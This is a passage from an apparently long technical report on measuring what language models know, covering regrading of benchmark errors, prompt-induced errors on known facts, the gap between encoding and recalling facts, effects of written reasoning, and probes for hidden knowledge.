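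The regraded sample should include some answers marked right, or the correction can only raise the score. Suppose a model scores 70% on 1,000 questions, and people accept 30 of 100 randomly chosen "errors". About 90 of the 300 answers marked wrong would then probably be correct, which would raise accuracy to 79%. If 4% of the answers marked right are wrong, accuracy falls to about 76%. The shares of 30% and 4% are close to what Feng and colleagues estimated for the labels of an existing dataset. With 100 regraded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% share runs from roughly 20% to 40%, so the corrected accuracy is uncertain by several percentage points.

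Regrading is more efficient when people concentrate on disputed answers. Feng and colleagues labelled all 167 answers on which their new grader disagreed with at least one of three judges, and a random sample of 233 from the other 831. Each of those 233 counted as 831/233, or about 3.6, answers in the final estimate. Without the random sample, they would have missed errors that all the graders shared.

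## Does the model know the fact under another wording or context?

Once an answer is confirmed to be wrong, the next step is to ask for the same fact in another way. A model that puts the Java Trench in the Pacific under one prompt, and correctly in the Indian Ocean under another, has probably stored the fact. Such tests need only the model's answers, so they also work on commercial models whose internal states outsiders can't inspect.

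### Wrong answers about known facts

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They collected six answers to each question, one with greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5, using a prompt with three worked examples. They labelled a fact known if all six answers contained the reference answer, and unknown if none did. Then they put the questions about known facts into new prompts and took one greedy answer from each:

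- **Truthful:** an instruction to give accurate, factual answers.
- **Persona:** a request for help in the voice of, for example, a nervous user or a grandmother.
- **Alice and Bob:** a story, complete with typing errors, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test.
- **False examples:** three worked examples with wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

The table shows how often the three models then gave a wrong answer about a known fact.

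| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| False examples | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The highest rates come from prompts that show the model a pattern of wrong answers, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. More surprisingly, Llama-3.1-8B changed the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox under the truthful prompt. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used ten prompts that resemble everyday requests. With these prompts, the same models made errors on 3.7–5.2% of known TriviaQA facts and 7.1–10.6% of known Natural Questions facts.

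Random sampling cannot explain these errors, because the new answers all came from greedy decoding. But the added text may not be the only cause. All the new prompts except the false-examples one had one worked example instead of three, and the researchers did not report a control with one example and no added text. Their own checks suggest that examples matter. The labels agreed in 92–94% of cases on average when the researchers varied settings such as temperature and answer length, but in only about 80% when the prompt had no examples. Hua and colleagues found that scoring can also exaggerate a prompt's effect, and here a program looked for the exact reference answer in the first five tokens. This problem seems minor, since a manual check of 40 apparent errors in *HACK* found only one correct answer.

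Different prompts caused errors on partly different facts. For two prompts, Simhi and colleagues divided the number of facts a model got wrong under both by the number it got wrong under at least one, and found values between 0.29 and 0.47. If both prompts cause equally many errors, roughly 45–64% of the facts the model gets wrong under one prompt are also wrong under the other. A model that still answers correctly after one change of prompt may therefore get the same fact wrong after another.

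In the 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to answer factually and precisely, whatever problems the text contained. This corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, but only 0.8–3.2% of the errors on unknown facts. They conclude that prompting can help only when the model has the knowledge.

Part of this contrast comes from how they chose the facts. Every known fact had produced six right answers under an earlier prompt, while the unknown facts had produced none, so almost any further change to the prompt might restore some right answers for the known facts. The truthful prompt already contained nearly the same instruction, yet adding the second one corrected 17–34% of the errors made under that prompt. Adding a neutral sentence of similar length instead would have shown how much the instruction's meaning mattered.

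Both studies leave out questions with one to five right answers, which are the hardest to label as known or unknown. These made up 3.4–5.3% of the questions in *HACK*. The low temperature helps keep this group small. If a model gives the right answer 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and the same wrong answer otherwise, it gives the right answer 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Some facts labelled known may also belong in this group, since six right answers in a row are compatible with a success rate as low as 61%.

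### Encoded facts and recalled facts

Calderon and colleagues built a more demanding test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. Each fact links two items, such as a band and a venue, in the order in which the article mentions them. An automated process wrote ten tasks for each fact:

- **Two encoding tasks** give the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, it answers a question about the next detail.
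- **Four recall questions** come without the passage. Two wordings of a direct question ask for the item that comes later in the article, and two wordings of a reverse question ask for the earlier one.
- **Four multiple-choice questions** repeat the recall questions with four options each.

Thirteen models answered every task eight times at a temperature of 1, both with and without *thinking*, meaning any working the model writes before its answer. A model passes a task if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without thinking. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four recall questions.

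One example is the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The encoding tasks would give the model a passage about the band that stops just before the venue's name. The direct questions ask where Oasis first played, and the reverse questions ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model's results put the fact into one of five profiles.

| Profile | Results for the Oasis fact | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma3-27B |
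|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Names the venue after the passage and passes all four recall questions without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Names the venue after the passage but needs thinking to pass all four questions | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Names the venue after the passage but fails at least one question even with thinking | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
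| Encoding failure | Cannot name the venue after the passage and fails at least one question even with thinking | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Cannot name the venue after the passage but passes all four questions with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

In the last profile, the model might work out that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Or the encoding tasks may have missed a stored fact.

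GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode nearly all the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 34% and 26% of them, respectively. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall has become the main bottleneck, and that making a model larger increases what it stores more than what it can retrieve. In the Gemma3 family, recall failures rose from 13% of all facts at one billion parameters to 32% at 27 billion. But only encoded facts can count as recall failures, and the smallest model had encoded very few. The smallest model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded and the largest about 47%, so recall also improved with size.

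Newer models do not always do better. GPT-5.2 encoded 92.1% of the facts and directly recalled 56.6%, both lower than GPT-5's results. Calderon and colleagues' summary for Google Research covers the same 13 models, so the latest ones profiled are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since superseded.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four. This difference would produce a gap even if every task were equally hard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts and know 0.9⁴, or 66%. Those figures are close to GPT-5's. In practice, results for the same fact are likely to be related, which would make the gap caused by the definitions smaller.

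The size of the gap also depends on which questions a user asks. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. For a user who asks only direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, the failure rate would therefore be 17% of encoded facts, about half the roughly 35% under the full definition, which requires passing all four.

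The stricter definition is defensible, because a fact the model can produce for only one question is of limited use. But to measure the effect of context alone, researchers should ask the same question with and without the passage and apply the same pass mark to both.

The passage may also let a model infer an answer it never stored. One passage in the test says when and where the Scottish band Love and Money formed, names three of its founders, and stops before the name of the bassist. These clues could help a model retrieve the name, Bobby Paterson, or narrow down a guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to limit guessing by excluding answers the passage made obvious and by switching thinking off. The smallest Gemma3 model encoded only 14% of the facts on the same passages, so the answers are not easy to guess from the text, but a larger model may be much better at inference. Testing a model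 on passages about events after its training would measure how often it can complete a fact it cannot have stored.

Other choices in the design seem to matter less. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from 50% to 99%, though recall failures became more common. Two automated graders, based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers. But the facts all come from Wikipedia, which probably appears more often in training data than most other sources. The 95–98% figure therefore may not hold for facts from sources such as company records or specialist journals.

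### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. These results suggest that strong models have often stored rare facts but cannot retrieve them, whereas earlier researchers usually attributed errors on such facts to the model not having stored them.

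The "any" and "all" rules weaken this argument too. Suppose a model passes each task independently 95% of the time for popular facts and 85% of the time for rare ones. It would count as encoding 99.8% of popular facts and 97.8% of rare ones, a gap of two points, but as knowing 81% and 52%, a gap of 29 points. The gap can therefore be narrow in encoding and wide in recall even if rarity makes every task harder by the same amount.

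The comparison between direct and reverse questions avoids this problem because the same rule applies to both. Berglund and colleagues named the *reversal curse*, in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer when the question starts from B. In the new test, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts on reverse questions, with GPT-5 dropping from 82.9% to 74%. These results cover only encoded facts, which might favour the direct questions because the encoding tasks have the same answers. But the difference remained when Calderon and colleagues included all facts, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people.

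The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. If the models had learned the link in only one direction, reverse questions should have been harder in this format too. Calderon and colleagues therefore treat the reversal curse as a problem of recall.

However, a list of options can help a model rule out wrong answers as well as reminding it of a name. For the band that Bobby Paterson formed "with three guys from Friends Again", the options were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question rules out Friends Again. A model guessing blindly would almost never pass on both wordings, but one that could rule out two options and guessed between the other two would do so about 13% of the time. The results show that models can often pick out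 the answer to a reverse question, which is easier than producing it.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar split after further training on a specialist subject. The model's score on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answer, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. Because the multiple-choice tests contain different questions from TriviaQA, these scores alone don't show that the model still recognized the facts it had stopped producing.

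*On the Tip of the Tongue* supplies only the first token of the right answer, which gives away less than a list of options because the model still has to produce the rest. As a control, it also supplies the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that had equal probability under the model beforehand. The control is needed because any plausible first token narrows the choice. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) uses similar cues to study failures to find ordinary words. It leaves out proper names, which behave differently in human memory.

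### Why rewording can flip answers without changing the total

Calderon and colleagues compared results for questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing with results for more conversational versions. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, which covered every model with and without thinking. This seems to contradict the Simhi studies, in which changing the prompt turned right answers into wrong ones.

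The studies measured different things. Calderon and colleagues compared how many facts a model got right under each wording, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the model gets 200 facts right only with the first wording and 200 others only with the second, the totals are identical, although the verdict has changed for 400 of the 2,150 facts. The Simhi studies started with facts that the model had answered correctly, so their error rates could count only losses. Those rates would be positive even if a new prompt corrected as many other answers as it spoiled.

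Calderon and colleagues varied the question in their WikiProfile test, while the Simhi studies kept the question the same and varied the text around it. WikiProfile took the majority of eight answers, which hides many small shifts. The Simhi studies relied on one greedy answer, which can flip when two candidates are nearly tied, and they covered only models with seven to nine billion parameters.

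Finding no significant results is only weak evidence that wording has no effect. With 104 comparisons and the correction that Calderon and colleagues used, an isolated effect would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant. Their results make a large, consistent advantage for one style of question unlikely, but they don't show that a particular answer would stay the same if the question were reworded. Answers alone also can't show whether a new wording greatly changed the model's internal states or only changed them enough to switch between two almost equally likely answers.

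### What written reasoning recovers

Thinking helps models recall facts even when the question needs no calculation or chain of deductions. In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap from nine points to two. For Gemini-3-Pro, the recall gap between rare and popular facts shrank from 21 points to 12.5.

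Calderon and colleagues estimated how often a model would get at least one of eight attempts right, and how often it would get nearly all eight right. In six models trained to think, both measures rose with thinking. The main cause therefore cannot be that thinking makes answers more varied, and so makes one of them more likely to be right by chance. More variety might turn eight wrong answers about Oasis into six wrong and two right, but it would not make the model name the Boardwalk almost every time.

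The results differed for the three larger Gemma3 models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step. They gave the right answer at least once for more questions but were consistently right for fewer, so more varied answers may explain much of their gain.

A second possibility is that the model infers the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues point out that thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts a model had not encoded, compared with 40–65% of the facts it had encoded. This difference is evidence for recall rather than inference, but it is not conclusive, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The two groups also differ greatly in size. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40 of the facts, so its recovery rate for that group is imprecise.

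Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied what written reasoning contributes. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with reasoning on or off, on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. They sampled up to 100 answers per question. Pass@k was higher with reasoning for every model and dataset, and nearly doubled in some cases. Questions that required several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

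To separate the effect of the reasoning's content from that of the extra computation, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple question templates. Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler alone produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. One copy of the sentence helped less than many, which suggests that the model used the additional tokens for computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

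The content of the reasoning also mattered, especially when the model had many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k and worked considerably better than filler of similar length. They call the effect *factual priming*, because related facts seem to make the answer easier to retrieve.

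In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it wrongly answered Jitari Malla. When given a list of the first nine kings, taken from its own reasoning, it correctly named Birendra. When filler replaced the list, it named the seventh king. This shows that the model had stored Birendra's name, but the list also changed the task, since the model only had to continue a sequence instead of finding the tenth king directly.

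Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash again, this time with web search, to check the facts in each piece of the model's reasoning. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were right when all the checked facts were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the shares were 41.4% and 26.4%. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts in the reasoning and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They fitted a line that predicts the success rate with false facts from the success rate without them. The slopes were 0.86 and 0.84, compared with an expected slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. Random noise in the success rates can also pull the slope below 1, so the evidence that false facts cause wrong answers is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

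*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and concluded that by default they do not reason as well as they could when recalling facts, but that reinforcement learning can improve this. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also improve recall when a model answers without reasoning. The training reinforces right answers that the model previously gave only rarely, so those answers must appear at least occasionally in the samples. When this works, it shows that a wrong greedy answer did not mean the model lacked the fact.

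### Tests for missing knowledge disagree

Many programs need a quicker way to decide whether a model knows an answer, for example so that it can decline to reply. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six such tests on multiple-choice questions. They used models from three families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tests were:

- the probability of the model's answer
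- the model's stated confidence
- a classifier trained on its hidden states
- a follow-up question about whether its answer is correct
- a follow-up question about whether it needs more information
- an extra option, "none of the above"

To check whether each test gave consistent results, the researchers added spaces or typing errors, shuffled the options, or put one worked example before the question. None of these changes adds relevant knowledge. They scored agreement from 0 to 1 by combining two overlaps, one between the questions a test marked as known before and after the change, and one between those it marked as unknown. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, shuffling the options reduced the probability test's score to 0.40. Adding a worked example reduced the "more information" test's score to 0.04, probably because the example showed the model replying that it needed no more information.

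Overall scores can hide these changes, just as they can hide the effect of rewording. Asking Mistral-7B whether its answer was correct detected knowledge gaps about equally well with the original and slightly altered prompts. But when the answer options changed places, the agreement score for this test was only 0.46, so it often flagged different questions. Stable verdicts can also be misleading. When the prompt included a worked example, the probability test gave almost the same verdicts, with an agreement of 0.97, but the model changed its answer to 32% of the questions that the test marked as known both times.

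Different tests also contradicted each other. On HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations, Mistral-7B's stated confidence and the "none of the above" test gave the same verdict for only 7% of questions. On MMLU, they agreed on 54%. Agreement as low as 7% can happen when one test marks nearly everything as known and the other marks nearly everything as unknown. Some tests use a cut-off to turn a score into a verdict, and Zhao and colleagues found that the usual way of choosing the cut-off sometimes gave values as extreme as 0.01 or 0.98. Resetting such values to 0.5 raised the stated-confidence test's agreement with itself when the answer options were shuffled from 0.05 to 0.48. Poor cut-offs therefore explain part of the disagreement, but much of it remained.

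Some disagreement between the tests is also legitimate, because they measure different things. Several estimate whether a particular answer is right, so their results can change when the model's answer changes, even if its stored facts don't. The stricter tests in this section can conflict for a similar reason. A model that always says where Oasis played its first gig, but never names the band when given the venue, knows the fact by the six-answer rule but not by the four-question rule.

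## Do the model's internal states favour the right answer?

Testing a model only by its answers can miss facts that it has stored but never outputs. Gekhman and colleagues looked for such facts in *Inside-Out*. They collected many possible answers to each question, scored each one, and checked whether correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones. Some scores came from the model's output probabilities and one came from a probe on its hidden states, so they could compare the knowledge detectable in each.

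### The score K

K measures how well a score ranks the possible answers to one question:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and it averages 0.5 if the scores are random. It is like an AUC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure.

A score can do well just by detecting which questions are easy, as the probe that Bulut rebuilt mostly did. Comparing answers to the same question prevents this. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a model's hidden states after it had read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. Probes that used a different model's hidden states usually did about as well, largely because the models tended to get the same questions right and wrong. A model's own states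 gave a clear advantage, about 5%, only on factual questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't.

Gekhman and colleagues used three *external* scores, which depend only on the model's output probabilities:

- **Answer probability** is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- **Length-adjusted probability** is the geometric mean of those token probabilities, which removes the penalty for long answers.
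- **Self-judgment** comes from a second prompt that shows the model the question and a proposed answer, and asks it to reply A for correct or B for incorrect. The score is the probability of A, counting only A and B.

The *internal* score comes from a probe that reads the model's hidden state for the question and a proposed answer together. A model has *hidden knowledge* if K is higher with the internal score than with the best external one.

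For example, when asked "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", Gemma-2-9B confused the Volvo B58, a bus, with BMW's B58 engine. The table shows six possible answers, two of them correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Self-judgment | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
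| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so K is 3/8. By self-judgment, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" ranks above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K is 8/8. Adjusting the answer probabilities for length lowers their K from 3/8 to 2/8.

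K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being correct and scores "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group". With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would have rejected all six answers. Self-judgment has the opposite problem, since it gives four answers more than a 90% chance of being correct and two of those are wrong.

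### Why producing and judging give different scores

A model's probability of writing an answer can differ greatly from its probability of calling that answer correct. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma-2-2B. The model's most probable ending for "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. It answered yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, although "mammal" was a fairly improbable ending for "A poodle is a kind of".

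In the poodle example, "dog" is a more natural way to end the sentence and takes probability away from "mammal", even though "mammal" is also true, so the example doesn't indicate missing knowledge. Answer probability measures both how likely the model is to use particular words and whether it favours the fact they express. Across many candidate answers, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the two kinds of score had a correlation of 0.76 for questions about categories and 0.58 for questions about synonyms. Among correct synonyms alone, the correlation was only 0.33.

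### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 1,683 to 1,770 questions each. The questions asked who a person had married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, or who wrote a book. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. Someone's profession would be easier to guess, since a few professions are very common.

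For each question, they took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. They added the reference answer when the model had not produced it, as happened for 64% of the questions on average. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference. In a manual check of 1,080 answers, its estimated accuracy was above 99%. High accuracy was easy to reach, however, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. Of the answers it accepted, 91–100% were correct, depending on the topic. Exact matching would have recognized only 19–40% of the correct answers.

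The probe was a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed any that overlapped with the test. For the marriage questions, they also ensured that no person named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the other way round. The probe therefore could not have learned the test facts from its training labels and had to rely on a more general sign of correctness.

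They used only training questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at a temperature of 2. If they had mixed correct answers to familiar questions with wrong answers to unfamiliar ones, the probe might have learned to recognize familiar questions. They trained one probe for each layer and used separate questions to choose the best one.

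Internal K was higher than the best external K for all three models on all four topics, and every difference was statistically significant. The average relative gap was 40%; an increase from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be a gap of that size. The gap averaged 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

Self-judgment was the best external score in every case. It also explains much of why Llama's gap was small, because the probe beat Llama's other two external scores by considerably more. Llama could often judge answers that it was unlikely to write, so its knowledge was less hidden by this definition, although a user who asked the question would still have received the wrong answer.

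### Right answers that never appear

*Inside-Out* reports that for 9% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, but the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer once the researchers had added it to the samples. The figure is 7.2% if the model must also give the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

That extra requirement should exclude almost nothing, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 has only about a 0.004% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. The two figures probably differ for some other reason, such as how the researchers counted the cases, so it is safest to treat them as a range.

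Luck cannot explain either figure. Each marriage question produced more than 200 different answers, so a random ranking would put a single correct answer first less than 1% of the time. But a single grading mistake can change the result for a question, because the reference answer must rank above every answer labelled wrong.

The probe's training might also have favoured the reference answers. Every correct training example matched its reference name, apart from minor differences such as capital letters, while the wrong examples came from a temperature at which text can become garbled. The probe may have learned to prefer names written in the reference's style, including those the researchers added by hand. This preference could help a reference answer score higher than badly formed samples, though it could hardly separate "Volvo" from "BMW". Adding wrong names from the same database would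 show how much style matters.

Written reasoning may help models produce some of these answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found that weaker models gained more from reasoning, and suggested that these models have more hidden knowledge. But they measured only the models' answers and tested different models from those in *Inside-Out*, so their results don't show that reasoning recovers the particular answers that a probe ranks first.

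### Decoding, selection and generation

Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose a final answer from the samples. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest answer probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
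| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| A correct sample whenever there was one | 44.3% |

Greedy decoding beat random sampling at a temperature of 1 by almost eight points, so random draws caused many of the errors in sampling. Choosing the most probable whole answer added only 1.1 points to the greedy score, so better search would have fixed few errors.

The probe added another 1.4 points by selecting answers that the model had produced but assigned a lower probability. This small gain is consistent with the results of Orgad and colleagues, whose probe helped most when the right answer appeared among the model's answers but did not dominate them.

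Adding the reference answer to the probe's options raised accuracy by a further 8.3 points. This gain measures a failure of generation, because the probe would have chosen the right answer if the model had produced it. The method is not a practical way to improve a model because it requires knowing the answer in advance. In this report's terms, these errors are representational failures, because the model gives the right answer almost no probability before any decoding rule applies.

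The last row shows that at least one sample was correct for 44.3% of the questions. The probe chose a correct sample for 23.7%, so for about 21% of the questions it chose a wrong sample when a correct one was available. Some of those correct samples were probably lucky guesses.

Even with the reference answer in the list, the probe scored a wrong answer highest for 68% of the questions. Greedy decoding was wrong for 78.8%, so the probe and the added answer together removed only about 14% of the errors. For the rest, the model may not have stored the fact, or its hidden states may hold the fact in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

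A large gap in K also doesn't guarantee a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap, yet the probe raised its accuracy only from 22.7% to 23.7%, or to 27.6% with the reference answer added. Llama had the smallest gap, but its accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4%, or to 34.5% with the reference answer added. One reason is that the gap in K compares the probe with self-judgment, while these gains compare it with greedy decoding. Another is that accuracy depends only on the top answer. With one correct answer and 200 wrong ones, K can be 0.95 while ten wrong answers rank above the correct one.

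### Is the right token among the top five?

A simpler way to look for unexpressed knowledge is to check whether the right answer appears among the model's most probable next tokens. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, describe a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but gives a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer. They report that on questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama3-8B's top token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, and at least one of its top five matched 57.9% of the time. They conclude that the model stores much more knowledge than it expresses in its answers.

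This is weaker evidence than a high K, because a token counts as a match if it shares just three consecutive characters with the right answer, as "Canada" does with "Canberra". The measure also gives full credit when four wrong answers rank above the right one, so lucky guesses can raise the score, as they can with pass@k.

The results for smaller models show how lenient the test is. Qwen2-1.5B answered only 1.2% of the questions about the most popular DBpedia topics correctly, but it scored 75.3% when the right answer could be any of its top 100 tokens. The 57.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed results, because they give Llama3-8B top-five scores of 48.3% for popular topics, 42.4% for less popular ones and 36.9% for rare ones, and no average of these can reach 57.9%.

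Tao and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. Their prompt allowed the model to say "unsure", and more than half of Llama3-8B's DBpedia responses were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. They removed the uninformative tokens, took the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue from there. On popular topics, this raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 9.8% to 13.6% and Llama3-70B's from 11.2% to 23.0%. The option to say "unsure" had therefore hidden some correct answers, especially in the larger model. But Llama3-8B gained only about four points, far less than one would expect from its top-five score. The method tried just one alternative token per question, so it could have missed answers that began with a lower-ranked token.

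### Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it

The probe and the self-judgment prompt both receive a proposed answer, which the model doesn't have when it answers a question normally. Including "Volvo Buses" in the input may help the model retrieve a fact that it did not retrieve from the question alone. The probe also reads hidden states from a separate run, not the one that produced "BMW". A high internal K therefore doesn't show that the hidden states that produced the wrong answer already favoured the right answer.

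Models may also learn to recognize a fact before they can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to judge proposed answers before they could give the answers, and at some stages they judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

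Hidden knowledge may therefore include facts that a model has only partly learned or has partly forgotten. Further training on those facts might help more than a better way of selecting answers.

The difference also appears in much larger models. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. If those judgments are independent, it would make both correctly in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88). However, rejecting a false score can require less knowledge than producing the true one. For example, if the false score reverses the result, the model only needs to remember who won.

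### Which wrong answers are on the list?

K also depends on how tempting the wrong answers are. If the Volvo list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", every score would have given a K of 1, with no sign of hidden knowledge. If the researchers had instead added four absurd answers to the original six, and every score had ranked them last, there would have been 16 pairs. K would have risen from 5/8 to 13/16 for self-judgment and stayed at 1 for the probe. The relative gap would have shrunk from 60% to 23% with no change in the model.

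Gekhman and colleagues drew the wrong answers from the model's own samples, which tends to produce tempting ones such as "BMW". Davidson and colleagues show how much the choice of wrong answers matters, using questions about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting a wrong song when it had held the same position in a neighbouring week than when it was a random song from the top ten.

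The definition of K in *Inside-Out* allows for several wordings of a question, but the experiment used only one. The Volvo question doesn't mention a bus, and adding that word might have led Gemma to answer "Volvo". In that case, the knowledge was hidden only when the question was ambiguous. The researchers also did not try to find the best prompts, so better instructions might have raised the external scores.

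The probe had another advantage, because it was trained on 2,000 labelled pairs of answers while the external scores had no training. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, which worked poorly, but other external scores might do better. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that the output logits already contain most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge. However, a more powerful probe might find knowledge that a linear one misses. The 40% gap therefore applies only to the scores they compared.

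## Does a probe find anything that the output probabilities lack?

A probe may succeed because it was trained on labelled examples, because it picks up clues in the text, or because it detects information that the model has but doesn't use when it answers.

### How a probe can mislead

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to sort words in a sentence into 45 types, such as nouns and verbs. In the *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing the labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its high score on the real task was little evidence of what ELMo had learned. A linear probe did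 almost as well on the real task (97.2%) but scored only 71.2% on the control task.

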